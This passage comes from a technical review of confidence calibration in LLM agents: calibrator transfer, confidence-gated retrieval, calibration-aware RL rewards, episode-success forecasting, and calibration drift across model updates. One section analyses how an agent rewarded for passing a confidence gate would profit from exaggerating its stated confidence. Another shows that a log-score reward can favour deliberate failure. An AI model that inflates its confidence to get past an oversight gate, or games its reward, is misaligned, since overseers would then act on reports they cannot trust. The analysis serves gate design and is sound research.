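A correction learned on one benchmark worked on some others but not all. A correction trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 from training on HotpotQA itself. But one trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, compared with 0.031 from training on HLE itself. The two ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644, but the correction trained on MMLU-Pro gave confidence estimates that were far too high for such hard questions.

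Zhang and colleagues then trained one general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA. But the GAIA calibrator had the better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and the better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). Always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the general calibrator had little ability to tell which runs would fail, despite its lower ECE.

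### Moving a predictor to a new agent

An operator may also want to keep using a predictor when the agent changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) tested a predictor that reads an agent's actions and the resulting feedback and stops the run early when it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. The data came from ten agents working on the same 500 coding tasks. For each agent in turn, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine.

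The predictor stopped 2,822 of 4,989 runs. When it forecast success, its average confidence was 96.6% and it was right 94.6% of the time. When it forecast failure, it was right in 305 of 357 cases, or 85%. Nearly half of the wrong forecasts of failure were for runs by Gemini 3 Pro, whose runs in the test data all counted as successes. Excluding that agent, forecasts of failure were right 92% of the time.

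Forecasts of success had a small error on average, but a large one for GPT-5 mini. The predictor stopped 235 of that agent's runs and forecast success, but only 78% of them succeeded. The 51 that failed made up more than a third of all false forecasts of success.

A different success rate could explain part of such an error. Suppose the predictor learned from agents that succeed 70% of the time and the new agent succeeds 50% of the time. The odds of success fall from 7:3 to 1:1, so the correction multiplies the predicted odds by 3/7. A forecast of 95% then becomes 89%. For GPT-5 mini, Cao's correction reduced the gap from 18.6 points to 14.2. The correction is only a diagnostic, because it requires the new agent's true success rate, which an operator doesn't know on the first day.

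Training a separate predictor for each agent could also create differences between the agents' calibration gaps. Cao therefore left two agents at a time out of the training data and used one predictor for both. The typical difference between the two agents' gaps was 1.8 points for forecasts of success and 3.9 points for forecasts of failure. Both were below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as evidence of a broad problem. The predictor was still overconfident by about 14 points when it forecast success for GPT-5 mini and by about 11 points when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6, regardless of which other agents supplied the training data.

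A second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not confirm either error. The predictor never became confident enough to forecast success for GPT-5 mini. It forecast failure for Opus 4.6 only 45 times, too few to tell whether the 6-point gap was real. The good average doesn't show that a 95% threshold is safe for the next agent. To check, an operator would have to let some of that agent's runs finish.

### Does recalibration lead to better retrieval decisions?

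A search agent can respond to low confidence by looking for more evidence. Comparing two confidence scores in live runs is difficult, because each score leads to different searches and different answers. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, avoids this by recording every stage in advance:

1. For each question, the model answers and reports its confidence with no evidence, and again after each of three fixed batches of text.
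2. An isotonic correction learns from separate questions how often answers given without evidence are right at each level of confidence.
3. The same gate then replays each recording, once with the raw confidence and once with the corrected one. It answers at 0.7 or above and otherwise retrieves the next batch. If confidence is still too low after three batches, it withholds the answer.

Both replays use the same answers and evidence, so only the correction can change the result. The table shows the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions; the gate withheld the rest. The last column shows the results when the agent always reads all three batches and always answers.

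| Model and questions | Raw confidence: right, wrong | Corrected: right, wrong | Always three batches: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1, 57.9 | 46.3, 9.4 | 83.0, 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.7, 28.9 | 78.7, 9.8 | 89.3, 10.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9, 39.0 | 75.9, 19.1 | 87.5, 12.5 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9, 83.8 | 3.3, 4.0 | 54.9, 45.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 45.6, 45.8 | 28.9, 7.1 | 61.7, 38.3 |
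| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 41.7, 53.7 | 38.8, 26.5 | 60.3, 39.7 |

The correction reduced wrong answers in every row. It also increased retrievals per question from 0.1–1.2 to 1.4–2.9. The agents gave more right answers on HotpotQA but fewer on MuSiQue, where the questions are harder.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and withholding earns 0, a threshold of 0.7 is appropriate when a wrong answer loses 7/3 points. Under that scoring, with no penalty for retrieval, GPT-OSS on MuSiQue loses 61 points per 100 questions with raw confidence and gains 12 with the correction. Always reading all three batches and answering loses 28. On HotpotQA, the same model gains 56 points with the correction but 64 by always reading everything, so the gate is worthwhile there only if the retrieval it saves is worth more than 8 points per 100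 questions.

The correction became less accurate as evidence accumulated. Before any retrieval, it cut Mistral's ECE from 44.2 points to 2.5. After three batches of evidence, ECE was 23.0 with the correction and 15.4 without it, and the other two models showed the same reversal. Mistral answered 32% of all the questions correctly without evidence and 76% after three batches. The correction had been fitted to the answers given without evidence, so it pushed confidence too low once the answers improved. On MuSiQue, the gate let Mistral answer only 7% of questions, although 55% of its answers were right after three batches. Chhikara suggests fitting the correction to the stage of the search, or refitting it with labelled answers from later stages.

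Even an accurate correction would estimate only whether the current answer is right, but the decision to retrieve depends on how much the next batch would help. At the same confidence, another search is much more useful if the agent hasn't yet read the decisive page than if the available sources conflict. A new batch turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time, but these averages don't identify which questions will benefit. Chhikara therefore recommends estimating the value of the next retrieval separately. The replay can't fully test such an estimate for a live agent, because the recorded evidence stays the same regardless of what the agent would have searched for next.

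## Training an agent to forecast its own success

Xuan and colleagues trained search agents to report confidence in a finished answer. An agent partway through a long task instead needs to estimate the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to make that forecast, but the usual reward tends to make its confidence worse calibrated.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Guessing can raise the reward but not lower it, because admitting ignorance gets the same 0 as a confident error. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training doesn't correct that confidence if it drifts upwards.

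*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct cause. The average reward on a question equals the total probability that the model gives to correct responses, with no bonus for spreading probability across several responses. Training can therefore concentrate nearly all the probability on one response. On a similar new question, the model may concentrate just as heavily on a wrong response.

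Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and tested it on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but by less than confidence did. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) found that the answers also become less varied. When three diagnoses per patient were sampled from a model trained only on correctness, on average just 62% were distinct.

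### Adding a proper score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

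p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The agent therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly whatever answer it gives, and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest reports, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

However, the incentive to improve is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the correctness-only reward. This may be why the same formula roughly halved the accuracy of Xuan and colleagues' search agents on one dataset.

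The logarithmic score is proper, but it cannot replace the Brier score because it can reward deliberate failure. With the logarithmic score, a right answer receives 1 + ln q and a wrong one receives ln(1 − q), where q is the reported confidence. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. Deliberate failure gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

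*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward has to be highest when q equals p, the true probability of being right. As confidence rises, f should never fall and g should never rise. When the agent reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Because f − g never shrinks as confidence rises, a designer only has to check this last condition near zero confidence.

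If a reward subtracts k times the Brier score, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k more than a wrong one, so k can be at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1. Tan and colleagues found that rewards failing this test can lead models to give wrong answers with low confidence on some questions in practical datasets.

These conditions concern the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Ma and colleagues proved that accuracy and calibration can conflict during training. If a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right, the change that raises accuracy fastest also raises average confidence. Their calculation compares confidence with a fixed level of accuracy, although rising accuracy also narrows the gap between the two.

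To solve this, they reward the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, and each reward affects only its own part of the response. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of correctness-only training, while RLCR's was lower.

### How well the combined reward works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

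| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Correctness-only training lowered ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose so much. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE got worse. In both cases, ECE equals the error rate and AUROC is 0.50, as they would be if the model reported 100% confidence almost every time.

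RLCR nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when asked to do this, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without being asked. On unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

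RLCR doesn't always improve discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. Before training, the model gave fewer than 5% of its answers a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model outputs, so a model that almost never outputs a confidence of 0.3 has little chance to learn when 0.3 would be right. After training, the success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

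Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise, perhaps because the missing paragraphs gave their model a visible reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues' solution is to start with supervised training on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

### Forecasting the end of an episode

All these methods score confidence in a single answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead trained an agent to state at every step the chance that its whole attempt, or episode, would succeed. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, learned from its own live runs on household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld.

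In each of 120 rounds of training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. Every step received the label of its attempt, Y = 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the basic version, a step with stated confidence c earned

r = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2 for a correctly formatted report.

The third term discourages reports near 0 or 1. Training then compared each step with the other attempts at the same task, using

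(Y − average Y) + (r − average r).

A positive value makes the agent's output at that step more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. The first bracket is +0.67 for every step of a successful attempt and −0.33 for every step of a failed one. In a failed attempt, the Brier part of r is 0.19 if the agent stated 0.9 confidence and 0.96 if it stated 0.2, so the second bracket favours the lower report. If the agent can't tell which attempts will succeed, the Brier part alone is highest on average when the agent reports 1/3 every time.

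Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, which cut ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. On the first three steps of each episode, they raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The success rate stayed at about 20%. A control agent that learned only from task success and correct formatting showed no clear improvement in ECE or AUROC.

### Learning the base rate

Most of the improvement in ECE came from a general fall in confidence. The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its episodes, but only 5.7% of its steps came from those episodes, which implies that failed episodes were about four times as long. Its average confidence was 47.5%, almost 42 points above the 5.7% base rate.

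An agent that always forecast the base rate, the share of steps in successful episodes, would have an ECE of zero. That share was 4.6% to 5.7%, depending on the version of the agent, so this constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores covered the same range, so the scores over whole episodes are little evidence that the agents learned more than the base rate.

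The term that discourages extreme reports also explains some of the remaining error. It makes the reward improper, so the best report for a true chance p is (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 18% at the 5.7% base rate. The basic version's average confidence was 16%, and its ECE was 0.115. Two other versions instead rewarded reports that differed from the group's average, and both had an average confidence of about 8% and an ECE of about 0.05.

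The early steps give better evidence of learning. About 20% of them belonged to successful episodes, so a constant forecast would score 0.15 to 0.16. The trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.229 for the untrained agent. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share that led to success rose with training from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

### Four comparisons

A high AUROC can arise because confidence is higher on easy tasks, because it follows the position of a step in the episode, or because the agent can foresee how this particular attempt will end. Hathidara used four comparisons to separate these causes:

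- The pooled comparison sets any step from a successful attempt against any step from a failed one, so all three causes can contribute.
- The between-task comparison gives every step its task's average confidence, which leaves only differences between tasks.
- The within-task comparison sets successful attempts against failed attempts at the same task, which removes task difficulty.
- The depth-matched comparison also requires the two steps to have the same position, which leaves only foresight about the attempt.

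| Comparison | Steps | Untrained AUROC | Trained AUROC, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks | First three | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within a task, depth-matched | All | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Only the pooled comparison improved reliably in all four versions. The between-task AUROC also rose in each version, but the rise was statistically clear in only one. Training did not detectably improve foresight about individual attempts. When Hathidara compared the trained and untrained agents on the same tasks, the within-task AUROC was slightly lower after training in every version. These differences could be due to chance, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures for both agents.

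A step's position matters most when whole episodes are scored. On the untrained agent's runs, ranking earlier steps above later ones gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the agent's stated confidence. Failed episodes run longer, so late steps mostly belong to failures. On the first three steps, the same ranking was no better than guessing. Matsnev found the same problem when multiplying confidences over a run.

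At the first step, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the within-task AUROC stayed at chance. The agent had learned to recognise some hard tasks from the start of an attempt, before receiving any feedback from the environment. It could learn this because when all six attempts at a task fail, the first bracket is zero for every step, but the training rule still rewards lower confidence more, so the agent learns to report less confidence from the first step.

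Training made little practical difference for an operator choosing which tasks to attempt. Attempting only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 36% before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the basic version raised within-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over the whole episode. The trained agent's within-task AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.51, about the same as guessing. The control agent, which had no calibration reward, scored 0.52, so the experiment doesn't show that the calibration reward caused the gain.

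Training can also make other measures of confidence less reliable. In separate experiments on recorded runs, the untrained model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did, but after training the stated confidence was the better predictor. In TextWorld and an online shopping environment, the AUROC of the word probabilities fell to about 0.4, so the model tended to assign higher probabilities to its words on steps that led to failure. A gate that used those probabilities would have needed replacing.

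### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

An agent that recognises hard tasks might have learned how often it is right, or only a simpler signal that usually goes with being right. In September 2026, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested this in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* by training ten open models to predict the probability that they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, before answering it. On topics held out of training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence.

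Yax and colleagues then compared accuracy with consistency, a measure of how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it always chooses the same option. A model that gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one, has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88.

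Trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed the consistency of the model's answers on more distant ones. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was often high on questions where it reliably chose the wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test topics resembled the training topics, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

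A model that is usually right can use the consistency of its answers as a shortcut for judging their accuracy, and the models learned this shortcut early in training. They learned to track accuracy itself later, and only on questions similar to the training data. The study used fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so it doesn't establish that agents learn in the same way. But it suggests that an agent trained on familiar tasks may give no warning when it repeats a mistake on unfamiliar ones. *Confident and Wrong* described that pattern in coding agents, whose failed patches were often similar.

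A model's confidence may also fail to reflect its own reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images. As the experimenters hid more of a model's reasoning, its confidence fell only slightly, and when they hid all of it, confidence rose again. An agent can't predict how an attempt will end if its forecast doesn't depend on what has happened during that attempt.

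### When confidence earns permission to act

In the training described so far, the agent gains nothing by getting past a gate. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse what changes when it does. Their agent receives a calibration score for every report and an extra reward if the gate lets it act. Suppose the gate's threshold is t, the true chance of success is p and the extra reward is worth b on the scale of the Brier score. Overstating p as t costs (t − p)² in expected score. If p is below the threshold, the agent therefore does better by reporting t whenever

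b > (t − p)².

This could happen if an operator used RLCR behind a gate that requires 90% confidence and gave the correctness reward only for tasks that pass it. An agent with a 40% chance of success would gain 0.40 on average by passing and lose 0.25 by reporting 90% instead of 40%. The agent would report exactly 90% for every task with a true chance of success between about 33% and 90%. If the gate opened gradually, the agent would exaggerate by an amount that depends on the size of the reward and the steepness of the gate.

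Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't always do all three of the following:

- choose the most useful action
- report its true chance of success
- act without asking

An agent that forecasts its success honestly and chooses the best action must sometimes defer. If it never defers, it has to exaggerate its chance of success or choose easier actions.

The proof is short. If the best action has a 70% chance of success and the gate requires 90%, the gate blocks an agent that reports honestly. The result therefore shows little more than that a gate sometimes blocks honest agents, which it is meant to do. The condition for exaggeration is more useful to a designer, because it shows how large the reward for acting can be before the agent gains by exaggerating despite the calibration score.

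The impossibility result assumes that the best action falls below the threshold on some tasks. It also uses a stricter definition of calibration than usual, under which the agent must report its true chance of success on each task. Suppose the best action has a 100% chance of success on half the tasks and an 80% chance on the other half. An agent that always chooses the best action and reports 90% is calibrated in the usual sense, with an ECE of zero, and always passes the gate. However, its reports don't help the gate distinguish the two groups.

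The analysis of exaggeration also assumes that the agent has information about its true chance of success that the operator lacks, that training finds the report that earns the most, and that every report is scored, including those on blocked tasks. In practice, the operator often never learns how a blocked task would have ended.

An operator who knows b can allow for exaggeration by raising the threshold. If b is 0.04 and the operator wants to accept tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, the threshold should be 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. The agent then reports exactly 90% for tasks with a chance between 70% and 90%, so they pass, and reports honestly on tasks below 70%, so they are rejected. This requires b to be the same for every task and no larger than (1 − m)², where m is the minimum acceptable chance. For a minimum of 90%, b can be at most 0.01.

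Detecting exaggerated confidence from outcomes can take many trials. About 150 outcomes at the same stated confidence are enough to detect an exaggeration of 20 points with 5% error rates, according to Lovén and colleagues' bound, but detecting one of 5 points takes about 2,400.

The experiment applied the reward formula to 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. Qwen2.5-7B produced 32 answers to each task, and a selection rule picked the answer with the highest combined payoff. With no reward for passing the gate, selection halved the Brier score relative to a single answer. With a large reward for passing, the score was 41% worse than with no reward. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the selected confidences fell between 0.7 and 0.8 when passing earned a reward, compared with 19% without selection. Two other models showed the same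 overall pattern.

The experiment confirms that selecting for this payoff favours reports just above the threshold. It doesn't show that an agent would learn to exaggerate, because no model was trained. The selection rule also had access to the correct answers. The confidences came from word probabilities because the model's stated confidence was nearly always 100%.

Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to keep reports honest. The first requires the agent to hand every task below the threshold to a competent person or model, and enforces this with a check. The second has a separate critic supply the confidence and rewards the critic only for calibration. The judge that Li and colleagues added to robot policies is close to the second design, because it was trained to predict whether the robot succeeded and got no reward for letting it continue. The critic needs the same information about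 the task as the agent, and its errors matter most near the threshold, where a small overestimate can let a bad action through.

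## A model that keeps learning behind a fixed threshold

Retraining can make a model lose old skills as it gains new ones, as the repair law for robot policies describes. But a gate's threshold can become outdated even when an update changes no skills, because the update can shift the model's scores without changing which answer ranks first.

Suppose a sorting robot chooses among three bins and, like KnowNo, keeps every option that scores at least 0.22. It acts if only one option remains and asks for help if several do.

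| Model | Paper | Plastic | Metal | Options that survive | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2 | Asks |
| After the update | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 | Acts |

If the item belongs in the plastic bin, the top answer is wrong before and after the update, so accuracy doesn't change. But the set no longer contains the right bin, and the robot now makes the mistake without asking. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer has the highest score, so an update can leave accuracy unchanged while changing how often the right answer's score clears the cutoff, which determines set coverage.

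### Coverage loss over a sequence of tasks

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured this effect in five language models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on eight sequences of tasks. Two sequences rotated through standard language tests, and others moved from general questions to law, medicine or code, or from easier to harder exam questions. After each task, they tested the model with thresholds they had set for 90% coverage before the updates.

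The worst case was Llama-3 8B on the GLUE language tests, where coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy moved by at most three points. Averaged over the five models and the seven sequences with fixed answer options, coverage fell by about 21 points and accuracy by 5 or 6. The eighth sequence, on writing code, needed a cruder measure of coverage. Coverage fell by 25 points for the larger Llama model and 18 for the smaller one.

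In the most striking example, Pythia-1.4B's coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after the model trained on film reviews. MNLI requires a model to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy changed by only two points, but it started at 0.30, and guessing among three labels gets 0.33, so the model had no skill to lose. It was also at or below chance on two of the other five tasks, QNLI (0.39) and RTE (0.49), which have two labels each.

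If the scores carry no information about the right label, coverage equals the average set size divided by three. The MNLI sets would then have held about 2.6 of the three labels before the update and 1.0 after it. That change still matters for a gate, because a robot that acts on single-option sets would have asked for help nearly every time before the update, then acted nearly every time after it and been wrong in two thirds of cases. But the example doesn't show a competent model becoming unreliable. Shihab and colleagues report starting accuracies only for this run, so the Llama result could have the same weakness.

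The run also ended better than the summary figures suggest. Average coverage over its six tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.67 after the first update, recovered after the second, fell to 0.66 after the third and then rose steadily to 0.93, above the target. This is hard to reconcile with the published average over three runs of the same model and sequence, which is a loss of 15 points with a typical spread of 1 to 3 points between runs. Coverage on MNLI and one other task had reached 100%, probably with sets that listed every option, so the final 0.93 isn't a good sign either.

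### Is score drift the cause?

To find out what drives the loss, Shihab and colleagues compared the change in coverage with the change in accuracy and with the shift in the right answers' scores, for every combination of task and update in the Pythia-1.4B run. They measured the shift in scores by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. The shift in scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage change, and the change in accuracy explained 18%.

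The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. Coverage at an old threshold is one point on the cumulative distribution of scores, so its change can't exceed the largest gap between the old and new curves. A fall from 0.92 to 0.61, for example, requires a gap of at least 0.31. Some correlation is therefore built in. The figure also comes from one model and one sequence, in which accuracy on several tasks was too close to chance to fall much. Still, the bound means that coverage can't fall unless the scores change, whatever happens to accuracy.

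Preserving accuracy didn't preserve coverage. On the mixed sequence, which alternates between several kinds of task, Llama-3 8B lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. Ten standard methods for reducing forgetting cut the accuracy loss to between 1.7 and 4.6 points, but the model still lost 23 to 30 points of coverage. The best method for accuracy, mixing 5% of the old training examples into the new ones, helped keep old answers right but didn't stop their scores from shifting.

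### Refitting the threshold

The threshold has gone stale, so refitting it should help. The table compares several ways to refit it, all on the same model and sequence.

| Method | Labelled cases it uses | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | None after the first fit | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task | The latest task's stored cases | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 200 stored per task | 11.4 |
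| One threshold from all tasks pooled | 200 stored per task | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay: one threshold per task | 200 stored per task | 1.8 |
| One threshold per task, large fresh sample | 1,000 new per task | 1.1 |

Calibration replay stores 200 labelled cases from each task and never trains on them. After every update, the current model scores the stored cases again, and the new cutoff is the 181st highest score it gives to a correct answer. The usual argument for split conformal prediction then applies to the updated model, because it was not trained on the stored cases or the new ones.

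Pooling the cases to set one threshold wastes the same labels, because coverage can still differ widely between tasks. Suppose two tasks are equally common, and a shared threshold covers 99% of cases in one and 81% in the other. The average is 90%, but a user who only brings the second kind of task gets 81%. With separate thresholds, most of the remaining error comes from sampling. A threshold set from 200 cases typically gives coverage about two points away from the target. In a test of smaller samples, 50 cases per task left a loss of 4.8 points.

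The method needs no new labels after an update, but it needs 200 labels for each task at the start, and the system must know which task each new case belongs to. If the cases themselves change, someone has to label new ones.

Refitting also restores coverage without making the model more accurate. (One of the study's tables shows calibration replay reducing the accuracy loss to 1.9 points, which can't be right because the method doesn't change the model; another table shows a loss of 8 points.) For a model at chance on MNLI, 90% coverage requires prediction sets that average 2.7 of the three labels, so the gate would trigger a question in almost every case. Shihab and colleagues don't report the size of their sets, so it is unknown how many extra questions the recovered coverage would require.

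### Confidence that follows knowledge

A confidence estimator that tracked changes in the model's knowledge on its own would need no labels after an update. Wang and colleagues call this property persistent calibration, and in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* they test whether estimators have it by comparing saved versions of language models. They trained some estimators on early versions of a model, then tested all of the estimators on answers from later versions.

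An ordinary test can miss the problem, as the Jeopardy results showed. Wang and colleagues compared the final version of Olmo 3 7B with one saved 40% of the way through training, using 4,960 TriviaQA questions. The final version gained 527 right answers and lost 226. On the other 85% of questions, both versions were right or both were wrong, so an estimator can do well by recognising which questions are easy.

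To demonstrate the problem, they took an early version's confidence in its own answers and attached it to later versions' answers to the same questions. These copied scores contain no information about what the model has learned since, yet their AUROC on the full set was about 0.83 to 0.85 for all three models.

A contrast set contains only the questions that one version of the model answers correctly and another doesn't. If confidence is copied from one version to the other, both answers get the same score, so the AUROC on this set is exactly 0.5. Recognising easy questions doesn't help tell the right answer from the wrong one, because both versions answer the same question.

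Selecting questions this way distorts calibration, because exactly half of the answers in a contrast set are right. Two honest confidences of 0.8 would look too high. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale each pair of confidences, p₁ and p₂, to the chance that each answer is the right one, given that exactly one is:

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] for the first answer, and the remainder for the second.

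The formula changes confidences of 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, and it changes two confidences of 0.8 to 0.5 each. It assumes that the two results are independent apart from the selection, but a version fitted to the data led to the same conclusions.

The table gives the AUROC on the TriviaQA contrast sets.

| Source of confidence | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an early version | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
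| Always favour the later version | 0.627 | 0.783 | 0.712 |
| Probability the model gives its own answer | 0.733 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Estimator trained on earlier versions | 0.748 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| Estimator trained on the tested versions | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.827 |

The last row shows what was possible with labels from the versions under test, which an operator would not have without new labeling. The rule in the second row uses only the fact that later versions tend to be better. For Olmo 3 32B, the estimator trained on earlier versions did worse than this rule.

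A stricter comparison gives equal weight to questions the model gained and questions it lost, so favouring the later version gives no advantage. On this comparison, the probability of the model's own answer was higher for the version that answered correctly in 63% to 68% of pairs, with ties counted as half. The estimator trained on the tested versions scored 67% to 69%. Even with fresh labels, confidence often doesn't reflect that the model has learned or forgotten a particular fact.

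Recalibration didn't solve this. For Olmo 3 7B, an isotonic correction fitted on earlier versions cut the ECE of the answer probabilities on the full set from 0.069 to below 0.02, but the contrast-set AUROC barely changed, from 0.733 to 0.734. An operator who checked only ECE would have concluded that the problem was gone.

### Why one version is a poor guide to the next

A confidence estimator that works well on one version of a model need not work well on the next, because many different rules can produce good confidence on a single version. To show this, Wang and colleagues trained one estimator on two versions at once, with true labels for the earlier version and random labels for the later one. It learned to judge the earlier version as well as before but was generally poor on the later one.

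Forward transfer worked better in practice than that experiment might suggest. An estimator trained on Olmo 3 7B when the model was 10% of the way through training had a full-set AUROC of 0.870 on the final version, compared with 0.885 for an estimator trained on the final version itself. Backward transfer failed, with the final version's estimator scoring 0.671 on the early version. This may be because features that exist early in training tend to survive, while an estimator trained late can rely on features that the early version hadn't yet developed.

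The study's proposed improvement is to train on several earlier versions instead of one. This raised Marin 8B's contrast-set AUROC from 0.642 to 0.806 but barely changed the result for Olmo 3 7B. Even for Marin, the measure that weights gains and losses equally rose only from 0.221 to 0.227, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the improvement may therefore come from better accounting for later versions being stronger.

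A separate judge that never changes can instead do worse on stronger models. Wang and colleagues tested a judge built on Qwen3-8B that reads a question and an answer without access to the model that wrote the answer. It matched the best estimator on Olmo 3 7B but fell behind it on the two stronger models, whose contrast-set questions the judge could answer less often. As an agent improves, a fixed critic can go out of date for the same reason.

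### Distillation that copies the teacher's certainty

The kind of update matters as well as the number. Training only on correctness tends to push confidence up, and *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how on-policy distillation can do the same. In this method, a student model writes a response and learns to match the word probabilities that a teacher would assign to it. In the paper's setup, the teacher is the same model with extra material in its prompt, such as a correct solution.

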